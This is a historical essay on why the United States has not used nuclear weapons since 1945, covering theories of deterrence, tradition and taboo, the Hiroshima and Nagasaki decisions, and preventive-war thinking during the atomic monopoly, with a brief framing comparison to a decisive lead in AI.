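# The nuclear taboo: why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, and whether similar norms could restrain decisive AI

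## The puzzle of non-use and the explanations offered for it

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a second on Nagasaki three days later. No state has detonated a nuclear weapon in war in the eight decades since. Political scientists call this record non-use, whatever the reasons for it. One explanation they have proposed is the nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, which restrains leaders more than the expected consequences alone would. Other scholars attribute non-use to fear of retaliation, the weapons' limited usefulness, the likely reactions of allies and voters, or a habit that leaders were reluctant to break.

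Few people expected nuclear weapons to go unused for so long. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that nobody at the time appeared to find the claim extravagant. By the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald points out in her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that when a weapon has served armies in one war, they rarely leave it unused in the next.

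### What deterrence leaves unexplained

The usual explanation is deterrence, the threat of retaliation by the target or its nuclear-armed ally. This can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons against each other from the late 1950s, when American territory became vulnerable to Soviet nuclear attack. But Tannenwald (1999) argued in *The Nuclear Taboo*, an article she later developed into a book, that deterrence explains many other cases poorly. Only the United States had atomic bombs until August 1949, and it kept an overwhelming advantage for years afterwards, yet it used none after 1945. In Vietnam it dropped conventional explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs on an opponent without nuclear weapons. Iraq could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons in 1991. Other nuclear states also held back. Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands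 in 1982 with conventional arms, and the Soviet Union accepted failure in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

Her list of opponents who could not retaliate needs some care, because China and North Vietnam both had ties to Moscow, which could have retaliated for them. The political scientist T. V. Paul also thinks deterrence is an insufficient explanation, but he grants in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (Paul, 1995) that the danger of a local war spilling over into the Soviet-American balance may have been a key reason for restraint in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Non-use in 1991 and in the first years after 1945 is harder to explain by deterrence.

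States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that have them, which is puzzling if the weapons frighten opponents. Paul counted ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states up to the early 1990s, and judged that the non-nuclear side started the war or launched the offensive in five of them. These included China's intervention against American forces in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in 1973, and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands. By his account, Egypt's leaders reasoned that Israel would save its nuclear weapons for a threat to its heartland rather than use them over the Sinai, which it had occupied since 1967. The Argentine junta discounted a British nuclear strike because it expected that the world would be angry with Britain and that Washington and Moscow would step in to prevent it.

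Paul reads both cases as evidence that the attackers counted on a taboo. The Argentine case supports him better, because Egypt's reasoning was based mostly on the stakes, and a planner could reach the same conclusion without supposing that anyone in Israel thought using nuclear weapons was wrong. Paul also relied in part on interviews and correspondence from 1990, when the officers and officials already knew how their wars had ended.

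### The weapons, and who can order their use

The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons. One kiloton equals the explosion of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Blast and heat cause most of the immediate deaths, and the explosion also gives off a burst of radiation. If the weapon explodes near the ground, it draws up soil and debris that come down as radioactive fallout, sometimes far downwind and in countries that have no part in the war. According to the historians Burr and Kimball (2015), in *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?*, American officials knew little of this in 1945 and thought of the bomb mainly as a gigantic explosive. In the 1950s came hydrogen bombs, which could have yields hundreds of times larger than the Hiroshima bomb's. By about 1960, designers could also make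 nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional explosives.

Strategic nuclear weapons are meant for targets in an opponent's homeland, such as cities, industry and long-range nuclear forces. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for battlefield or regional targets and often have a lower yield. The distinction matters for explaining non-use because a small weapon exploded over troops in an empty desert, or over warships at sea, might kill hardly any civilians. The objection to massacring civilians would then lose most of its force. If leaders still refused on moral grounds to use the weapon, they would be objecting to the weapon itself.

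Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the order does not require the agreement of Congress or the secretary of defense. In 1946 Truman denied the armed forces custody of the bombs and gave it to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, but the president alone kept the authority to order their use, and has held it ever since. Explaining American non-use therefore means explaining what fourteen presidents decided and what their advisers did or did not present to them.

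### Danger, usefulness and opinion

Several explanations for non-use do not rely on a taboo. Deterrence theorists such as Kenneth Waltz point to the damage a nuclear exchange would do and the uncertainty about where a war would stop. If fear of retaliation or escalation held presidents back, the records should show them asking what Moscow or Beijing would do next, and they should have been least restrained when American territory was safest.

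Military utility means how much a nuclear weapon would achieve on a given target compared with the conventional weapons available. If this explained non-use, one would expect generals to complain that the target is too scattered, that the stockpile is too small to spend on a secondary theatre, or that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere, and to recommend use once a suitable target turned up. Tannenwald, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, groups these considerations with other practical ones, such as a shortage of aircraft or units that were not ready, and calls them all materialist. In all of them, leaders judge a nuclear strike by its consequences for American interests and never by whether it is right.

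Opinion is harder to classify. Allies can withhold bases and troops, neutral governments can turn towards the other side, and voters can punish a president. Paul lists the wishes of alliance partners and domestic opposition among the restraints a non-nuclear attacker may count on. If allied or world opinion was decisive, diplomats should have warned of lost support, and the restraint should have loosened when allies consented. If domestic opinion was decisive, presidents should have spoken of elections and protests, and felt freer when the public favoured a strike. (How far the American public objects is disputed; *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found only a weak aversion.) If allies and voters object because they find the weapon abhorrent, a president who cares only about their support is still responding to their moral belief. Tannenwald therefore allows public opinion to count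 as evidence for either side, depending on its moral content and on how leaders used it in their reasoning.

### Convention, tradition and taboo

For Schelling, nuclear weapons are different largely because people perceive them as different. He calls this a convention, something people observe as if they had agreed on it. He argues that limits in war hold best at a line both sides can recognise without negotiating, such as the one between using no nuclear weapons and using one. Once somebody has used one, the war has no natural stopping place, because no such line separates a small weapon from a slightly larger one. The convention therefore covers low-yield weapons too. Schelling recalled a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, which American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed without argument, as if the objection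 were too obvious to state.

If this account is right, we would expect leaders to worry about precedents and thresholds, treat a small nuclear bomb much like a big one, and spend money to avoid having to use either. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had spent money for this reason. Through the 1960s it officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, while spending heavily on aircraft to drop conventional bombs, which would have been useless in any war that was bound to go nuclear.

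Paul's own explanation is a tradition of non-use. His 1995 article used the word "taboo" in what he called a loose sense, but *Taboo or tradition?* (Paul 2010) rejects it. He argues that the horrendous effects of a nuclear attack would damage the attacker's reputation, so nuclear states deter themselves, and repeated restraint becomes a tradition. He objects to "taboo" because a real taboo forbids even talk of breaking it, whereas nuclear states write plans for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. A tradition can also give way if circumstances are pressing enough. If Paul is right, we should find leaders discussing the option fairly openly, rejecting it because of their country's reputation or the precedent it would set, and keeping it in reserve for an emergency. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, also prefers "tradition". He adds that a single violation would easily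 disrupt a tradition, while a taboo could survive it, though nobody has had occasion to test this.

Tannenwald defines the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, that is, before the opponent has used any. It consists in the belief about the behaviour and not in the behaviour; a president who refrains only because he has no bombs to spare is not observing a taboo. A norm, in her vocabulary, is a shared standard of right and wrong, and a taboo is an especially forceful norm that guards a society against something dangerous. She separates three effects that such a norm can have:

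- Regulative: the norm constrains something people might otherwise do, as when a president who would like to use a bomb holds back because of the rule against first use.
- Constitutive: the norm shapes the categories people think in and their idea of who they are, as when officials class nuclear arms as "weapons of mass destruction" and hold that a civilised state does not use them.
- Permissive: the norm draws attention away from other things, as when revulsion at nuclear weapons makes very heavy conventional bombing seem acceptable by comparison.

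She searches the archives for "taboo talk". In its weaker form, leaders mention the taboo as a drawback of using the bomb because of how other people would feel. In its stronger form, they say that using the bomb would simply be wrong, or that Americans do not do such things, without weighing the consequences. She also tracks who bears the burden of proof. In 1945 it fell on the few officials who doubted that the bomb should be dropped on Japan, and she expects it to shift over the decades to anyone who proposes a nuclear strike. Leaders who have fully absorbed the belief may not mention it at all, which is a problem for a theory that relies on what they said.

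Tannenwald claims only that no explanation of the whole pattern of non-use works without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) partly answers Paul's objection about war plans. It accepts that this prohibition, unlike other taboos, allows states to own the forbidden object and prepare to use it, but points out that leaders themselves called it a taboo from the early 1950s and acted as if it were one. This shows that they felt constrained, but not that they shared the belief, and some plainly did not. William Burr, reviewing her book for the Arms Control Association in *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, found the case for a taboo persuasive on the whole but thought that ordinary calculations about consequences, above all the risk of a wider war, had mattered more in Korea than she concedes. He and Kimball later defined the taboo to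 include military, bureaucratic and practical hurdles. That definition describes the restraint well enough, but it is too broad to let us ask whether moral belief added anything to those hurdles.

### Where the taboo came from

Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo developed partly against the wishes of the most powerful state, whereas a sceptic would expect powerful states to make the norms that suit them. Nuclear weapons carried no particular stigma in 1945. The UN General Assembly took a first step towards one in January 1946, when its first resolution called for the elimination of atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission turned the phrase into a formal category that set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart from conventional ones. Vannevar Bush, who had directed the US government's wartime research, drafted the original wording and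 later wrote that he had been thinking chiefly of biological weapons.

The Soviet Union, for its own reasons, also repeatedly proposed bans on nuclear use while building a bomb. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council gathered 500 million signatures for prohibition, according to Tannenwald. A broader movement began in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test. Nuclear tests were scattering fallout worldwide, and scientists had already found radioactive strontium in animal bones and milk. Church groups, scientists, housewives and students in North America, Western Europe and Japan demanded an end to testing, and taught the public to think of the bomb less as a large explosive and more as a poison.

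John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, told colleagues in October 1953 that they must somehow "remove the taboo", and the administration spent several years trying to persuade the public that tactical nuclear weapons were ordinary arms. It also kept peace groups under surveillance and suppressed information about radiation. The campaign had failed by the end of the decade. The nuclear powers suspended testing in 1958 and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. The non-aligned states used their new majority in the General Assembly to pass resolutions against nuclear use from 1961. The United States opposed a general ban, but it accepted a first legal limit in the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with some exceptions.

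Tannenwald's account of how the norm developed includes popular pressure, great-power rivalry, the consciences and convictions of individual leaders, and repetition. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear explosion, for whatever reason, made people expect restraint more in the next one, until they came to see it as an obligation. Prudence and taboo might therefore both be right as explanations, but for different years. A shortage of bombs in 1950, for example, could have helped to produce a moral rule by 1970. Chance also played a part. Tannenwald suspects that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

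### What to ask of each case

The explanations overlap, and leaders often gave several reasons at once, but some questions help to separate them. Did American leaders consider using nuclear weapons in a given war or crisis, and how seriously? Would a nuclear weapon have done something that conventional weapons could not? Could the opponent or one of its allies have retaliated? Did the generals, the diplomats, an allied government or the president object, and on what grounds? The grounds matter because a general's objection that there are no good targets would end if one were found, but a president's refusal to kill children would not.

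## Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. He knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, which had been running since 1942. He got his first full briefing on 25 April from Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, the project's head. The meeting lasted at most 45 minutes, and Truman complained that he did not like to read papers. Groves reported that the first bomb should be ready about 1 August, and that Japan had always been the expected target. Stimson, in a shorter paper, called the bomb "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history", but he was worried about the years after the war, when other countries would have it too.

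Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2020) that the bombing resulted from many smaller decisions and assumptions going back to late 1942, rather than from a single decision to drop the bomb. Groves later described the president's part as "one of noninterference". Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of the declassified documents, notes that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. The documents support Bernstein's view, but no record has come to light of part of Truman's meeting with his military chiefs on 18 June. They met to discuss invading Japan and also talked about "certain other matters", probably the bomb.

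### Choosing cities

A Target Committee of officers and scientists met in the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's Los Alamos office on 10 and 11 May. According to the minutes in Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945), the committee looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that a blast would damage effectively and that were unlikely to be bombed by August. It needed the last condition because the American air force was burning Japan's cities so quickly. Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015) recounts that the committee had struck Tokyo off the list because it was already "rubble".

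The committee put Kyoto first, then Hiroshima, Yokohama and the arsenal at Kokura. Kyoto had a million inhabitants and was an intellectual centre, so the committee thought its people "more apt to appreciate the significance" of the weapon. Hiroshima had an army depot and a port in the middle of an industrial city, and the surrounding hills might focus the blast. The members wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan, and a first use spectacular enough for the rest of the world to recognise the weapon's importance. They agreed to aim at a small, strictly military target only if it lay inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted.

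Malloy finds in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare* that planners in Washington first discussed a military target, and that the assumption of a city apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, largely from technical worries about delivering and exploding the weapon. Considerations of military utility were thus a reason to bomb a city in 1945, though they later became a common reason not to use nuclear weapons.

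Stimson also chaired an Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy. On 31 May its members advised against giving any warning and agreed that the best target would be an important arms factory with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Bernstein reads this choice of target as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since it let the members name a factory while knowing that families lived around it. On 21 June the committee confirmed its advice and recommended cancelling a wartime agreement that required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb on anyone else. That agreement was the only formal check an ally had on the decision.

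### The rule that bombing had already broken

On the night of 9 March 1945, American aircraft dropped incendiary bombs on Tokyo, starting fires that by most estimates killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people. American bombers went on to burn dozens of other cities. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the air force planned to eliminate every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946.

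Stimson disliked this. He had a promise of only precision bombing in Japan, and then he read in the newspapers about a raid on Tokyo that broke it. In a diary entry that Wellerstein quotes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Stimson recorded the air force commander's answer that Japanese industry was scattered among its workers' houses, so the air force could hardly destroy one without the other. Stimson did not press the point, but he forbade any attack on Kyoto without his permission. On 6 June he told Truman he worried that bombing whole cities might damage the country's reputation and might also leave no suitable target for the atomic bomb.

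Bernstein describes men like Stimson as caught between an older morality, which opposed the deliberate killing of civilians, and a newer one that accepted almost total war. An essay in History News Network's *Truman on Trial* goes further and argues that Truman and the commanders most involved had "no moral difficulty" in moving from firebombs to atomic ones. That seems right for the air force planners and too strong for Stimson, who was troubled by the raids but let them continue. The old rule against killing civilians still made men like him uneasy but did not stop them, and there was not yet a separate rule against atomic weapons. Tannenwald therefore treats Japan in 1945 as the origin of the taboo.

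### Protest inside the project

A few people objected. On 29 May General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, warned of the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of the bomb. He is the only high official whose doubts about using it on cities are on record from before Hiroshima, according to History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings about First Nuclear Use* (2015). His concern about what other people would think of the United States is close to what Paul later called self-deterrence.

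The fullest protest came from the project's laboratory in Chicago, where in June a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, rejected a surprise attack on Japan and recommended demonstrating the bomb on a "desert or a barren island". Its members, who included the physicist Leo Szilard, expected a nuclear arms race to begin the morning after the first demonstration. They believed that only international control could stop the race, and that other countries would be less willing to accept such control if the United States had been the first to use the bomb in war. On 16 June a panel of four senior scientists (Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi) favored early military use, though they wanted Washington to tell its main allies about the project first.

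Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, argued on 27 June for giving Japan a preliminary warning, so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Of the surviving objections, his comes closest to the language of a taboo, because he appealed to what kind of country the United States was. Szilard then collected about 68 signatures from Manhattan Project scientists for a petition to the president, dated 17 July. The signatories warned of an arms race and asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms before using the bomb, but they did not reject military use outright. Truman, who was in Europe, never saw the petition.

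Although the United States was a democracy, voters could not object to the bomb because it was kept secret from them. The scientists who knew about it could appeal only to officials who were already planning the attack, and Groves kept one of these scientists, Szilard, under surveillance.

### The order and the two attacks

Stimson's one success was getting Kyoto taken off the target list, over the resistance of Groves, who still called this "interference" in an interview in the early 1960s. Stimson put the case to Truman for the last time on 24 July, at the Allied conference in Potsdam. His diary gives a strategic reason: destroying the old capital would make the Japanese so bitter that they might side with the Russians after the war. Truman agreed emphatically, and Nagasaki took Kyoto's place.

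On 25 July General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, ordered the air force to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed. Further bombs were to follow as soon as they were ready. Truman signed no written order, and the commanders in the Pacific did not have to consult him again. On 26 July the Allies demanded Japan's surrender without mentioning the bomb.

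An American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August. On 9 August a second American aircraft set out for Kokura, but its crew could not see the city and bombed Nagasaki instead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nagasaki — 71 years later* (2016) notes that Nagasaki had the Mitsubishi industrial works but no major concentration of troops. Wellerstein adds that personnel on Tinian, the island from which the bombers flew, had decided some details of the timing without consulting the president or the cabinet.

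Nobody knows how many people died. *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (Wellerstein, 2020) finds that published figures cluster around two sets of estimates. The lower set, from studies in the 1940s, gives about 70,000 dead at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki. The higher set, from a 1977 recalculation, gives about 140,000 and 70,000. Soldiers made up fewer than a tenth of the casualties at Hiroshima.

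### What Truman understood

Truman's diary entry for 25 July is hard to reconcile with the list of cities. He wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not at women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Bernstein and Richard Frank, another historian of the war, suggest that he either failed to grasp the bomb's power or was deceiving himself.

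Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, takes the entry literally. He argues that Stimson, anxious to save Kyoto, had contrasted a civilian Kyoto with a military Hiroshima, and that Truman came away thinking Hiroshima was a military base. Truman also may not have expected a second bomb so soon after the first. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July gave dates of about 6 and 24 August, but these dates covered only the plutonium design, and the first bomb used uranium.

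On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein describes further evidence from the drafts of Truman's 9 August radio address. The second draft, written after the bombing of Hiroshima, called the city "purely a military base" and said the Americans had not wanted to kill women and children. On the morning of 8 August, Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the damage, and newspapers began to report enormous casualties. When Truman spoke the next evening, he dropped the word "purely", calling Hiroshima "a military base", and said the Americans had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible".

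Wellerstein acknowledges that this does not settle the matter. The fifth draft still had the word "purely", even though it borrowed language from a letter that a State Department official wrote on 8 August. Someone probably kept the word after the damage reports arrived, which could mean that the correction was slow or that the fiction was deliberate. From the second draft onwards, the speech also warned that later bombs would kill thousands of civilians, so Truman was at least willing to threaten what he said he had avoided.

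Malloy treats the "military base" claim as part of an official campaign to deny that the United States had targeted civilians. That explains the broadcast better than it explains a private diary, although Truman seldom kept one and may have meant it as raw material for later use. Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, lent Wellerstein's reading some support when he complained to an interviewer in 1949 that Truman had told him they would hit only military objectives. Kuznick, who reports the remark, is a critic of the bombings and does not believe that the planners, who aimed at the civilian part of the city, had any such illusion. Reviewers have mostly been receptive to Wellerstein. Lauder, a former intelligence official, finds a "strong case" in *The Burden of the Bomb* that Truman thought he was sparing civilians, and Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*,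 calls this the book's most original and provocative argument.

If Wellerstein is right, Truman did hold a moral rule in July 1945, and he did not notice that his advisers' choice of target violated it. But it was the old rule against killing women and children, and he had no objection to dropping an atomic bomb on soldiers.

### Why they used it, and whether they had to

Stimson gave the standard justification in a 1947 magazine article, arguing that the bomb spared the United States an invasion that would have killed enormous numbers of people. American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision* recounts that at the meeting on 18 June, Marshall had indeed recommended landing on the southern island of Kyushu in November, as the "least costly worthwhile operation" after Okinawa. According to The New Atlantis' *Why Were They Dropped?*, military planners predicted up to 46,000 American dead, but post-war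 defenders of the bombing spoke of hundreds of thousands of casualties or even a million. One defender, Robert Newman, replies that the slaughter on Iwo Jima and Okinawa had frightened American leaders more than the planners' figures suggest. Even the lower figure would have been reason enough for a president who regarded the bomb as a legitimate weapon.

Wellerstein disputes the idea that Truman chose between bombing and invading Japan. Truman's government intended to do both, while also blockading Japan and bringing the Soviet Union into the war. Wellerstein finds no evidence from the time that anyone gave Truman separate casualty figures with and without the bomb.

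Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that the real audience was Moscow. In his account, Truman delayed the Potsdam conference until scientists had tested the bomb, hoping to strengthen his hand over Eastern Europe and to end the war before Soviet troops took Manchuria. Some of the evidence is striking. In May Stimson called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy, and Truman told a former ambassador to Moscow that he wanted to put off talks with Stalin until after the test. Walker, in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, a survey of the scholarship, reports that most historians rejected Alperovitz's claim that diplomacy came first but accepted that it played some part. Bernstein and Sherwin both concluded that the main aim was to end the war quickly. For Bernstein, any leverage over the Soviet Union was "a bonus". He considered five alternatives:

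- waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war
- demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area
- softening the demand for unconditional surrender
- following up Japan's peace feelers
- relying on conventional weapons alone

American leaders, he argued, thought each of these less desirable, less feasible or riskier than using the bomb.

Historians can cite Truman's own papers for almost any view of the bombings. After Stalin promised him at Potsdam to attack Japan in mid-August, he wrote in his diary, "Fini Japs when that comes about". The next day he told his wife that the war would now end a year sooner, but wrote in his diary that Japan would surrender before the Russians entered the war, once the bomb appeared over its cities. Walker finds these notes fascinating but inconclusive.

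Someone can think the bombs were unnecessary and still think Truman acted in good faith, as the historian Herbert Feis did in 1961. Feis accepted the conclusion of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of 1946, that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bombs, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. But he thought the use of the bombs was justified because American leaders believed it would save lives. Frank has since attacked the survey's reasoning, and according to a defence of Truman published by the History News Network, nobody gave the president such a confident forecast in 1945. Wellerstein notes that the survey's staff had an interest in playing down the atomic bomb because they wanted a large, independent air force.

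Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, a historian who works with Japanese, Soviet and American sources, gives the Soviet attack more weight than the bombs in Japan's surrender. In July, American codebreakers read diplomatic cables in which Japan's foreign minister asked Moscow to mediate, unaware that Stalin had already agreed to join the war. The Soviet declaration of war ended that hope. But the foreign minister had also rejected unconditional surrender in the cables, and Hasegawa stresses that the government in Tokyo could not agree on concrete terms. Even after two atomic bombs and the Soviet attack, Japan's first offer required that the emperor keep his position. Wellerstein thinks nobody can fully separate the causes, and he doubts that Nagasaki changed any minds in the Japanese high command.

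These accounts disagree about what the Americans wanted, but none of them suggests that the officials in charge regarded the bomb as a forbidden weapon. Neither Japan nor anyone acting on its behalf could retaliate in kind. The war was total, the weapon was new, and a democratic government used it twice in four days despite doubts among its own officials and protests from scientists who had helped build it. A few supporters of the attack even hoped that showing the world the bomb at its worst, on a city, would keep anyone from ever using one again.

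### The order of 10 August

On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memorandum that the core of another plutonium bomb was ahead of schedule and that the air force could use the bomb within about a week. Handy's order of 25 July allowed it to do so without further permission. Marshall wrote at the foot of the memorandum: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and did not like killing "all those kids".

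This was the first time a president held back an atomic bomb. Wellerstein believes Wallace's account and thinks Truman acted because he had finally learned what the weapon did to a city. Wellerstein dismisses Groves's later attempt to take credit for the halt, since in August Groves was doing all he could to get the next bomb ready. Truman kept returning to the subject, and in notes for a speech that December he described the bomb as a force for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings".

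There was also a practical reason to wait, because Japan had offered to surrender that same day. Another bomb might have killed the leaders who were about to accept terms, or hardened those who opposed surrender. Truman could still be harsh about the enemy. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, quotes his 11 August letter to a clergyman who had criticised the bombings. Truman wrote that nobody was more disturbed about the bombs than he was, but he cited Pearl Harbor and the murder of American prisoners, and said that bombardment was the only language the Japanese seemed to understand.

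The order paused atomic bombing and transferred authority over it to Truman, who could decide to resume it. The order did not cover conventional raids, which the air force stepped up and continued until the emperor accepted the Allied terms on 14 August.

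## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. By then it had helped communist governments take power across Eastern Europe and had blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, yet the United States had neither attacked it nor given it an ultimatum. Because no other state could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, the monopoly is a better test of explanations other than nuclear deterrence than most later cases. It is also the closest historical parallel to one state having a decisive lead in AI.

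### Bombs in pieces

Few Americans knew how weak the monopoly was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. The Department of Energy gives the official count in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher totals, perhaps because the two sources counted at different times of year while the stockpile was growing quickly.

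| Year | Bombs, official count | Combined yield, official (kilotons) | Bombs, higher series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |

Even these figures overstate the arsenal, because the bombs were stored as parts. When the Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman in April 1947, it probably had enough components for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any. Someone present recalled that the president "looked grim and gray", according to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002). Military planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and the armed forces did not have enough trained teams to assemble the few they had.

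The historian David Alan Rosenberg described the practical difficulties of an atomic attack in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). Thirty-nine men needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. It weighed about five tons, and the ground crew had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over the pit and hoist the bomb into the bay. Through 1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29 bombers modified for the job, all in one unit in New Mexico, and each could carry a single bomb. They could not fly from American soil to most Soviet targets and back, so an attack required bases abroad and therefore the consent of allies, above all Britain. By June 1950 more than 260 aircraft could carry atomic bombs.

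### Seventy cities and the Red Army

American war planners intended to use whatever atomic weapons they had. George Lincoln, a senior army planner, wrote that another war would be an Armageddon and "we must count on the use of atomic weapons" (quoted in Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000). Under Pincher, a set of draft plans from 1946, bombers would strike immediately from Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for a possible invasion. The chiefs of staff approved a successor, Broiler, in November 1947. It mainly targeted Soviet industry, and its planners treated civilian suffering as a bonus.

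In Crankshaft, a 1948 war plan, American planners considered attacking the Soviet people directly to break their will, instead of destroying factories. They decided against this for the time being because they did not know enough about how killing civilians affected morale, and they did not give moral doubts as a reason.

In October 1948 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked what such an attack would accomplish. A committee of six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported back in May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* examined a plan to strike 70 urban areas in about 30 days, and assumed that every bomb would reach its target. The committee predicted up to 2.7 million deaths, another 4 million casualties, and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It expected oil refining to suffer most, and fuel shortages to eventually immobilise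 much of the Soviet army.

But the committee judged that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the country. For most Soviet citizens, it would confirm the official propaganda about foreign powers and strengthen their will to fight. It also would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. According to the historian David Holloway, the chiefs then wrote the assumption that bombing alone would not defeat the Soviet Union into their next war plan, Offtackle.

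Even so, the committee did not advise against using the bomb. Harmon and colleagues considered it the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and thought the advantages of using it early would outweigh everything else. They warned that atomic bombing would set a pattern for all sides to use any weapon of mass destruction, a concern close to the one about precedent in Schelling's account. The chiefs, the country's most senior officers, replied that the Soviet Union would use such weapons whatever the United States did. They also argued that all warfare was destructive to some degree, and so in 1949 still placed the bomb on the same scale as other weapons.

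### The case for striking first

Advocates of preventive war knew that the monopoly would end. Once the Soviet Union had bombs, it could attack without warning, and no air defence would stop every bomber. They accepted that a war now would be terrible but argued that a later one would be worse. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm and trusted ally before that country could produce a weapon. He regretted that Americans appeared to be idealists.

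The philosopher Bertrand Russell reached a similar position because he wanted world government. From 1945 he argued that the United States should use its temporary advantage to press the Soviet Union, by threatening war if necessary, into joining an international authority with control over atomic energy. He expected Stalin to give way, but accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being ready to carry it out. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, found that Russell did publicly advocate a form of preventive war. Russell denied it for a time, then told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, privately told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet army left Berlin and eastern Germany.

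The idea went further inside the American government than Truman's later account suggests. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, an evaluation board under Karl Compton, who headed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that only offensive measures would be an effective defence and that the country should revise its notion of aggression. Gentile recounts that the Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. Forrestal's covering letter referred to legislation that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" against an attack that had not yet happened.

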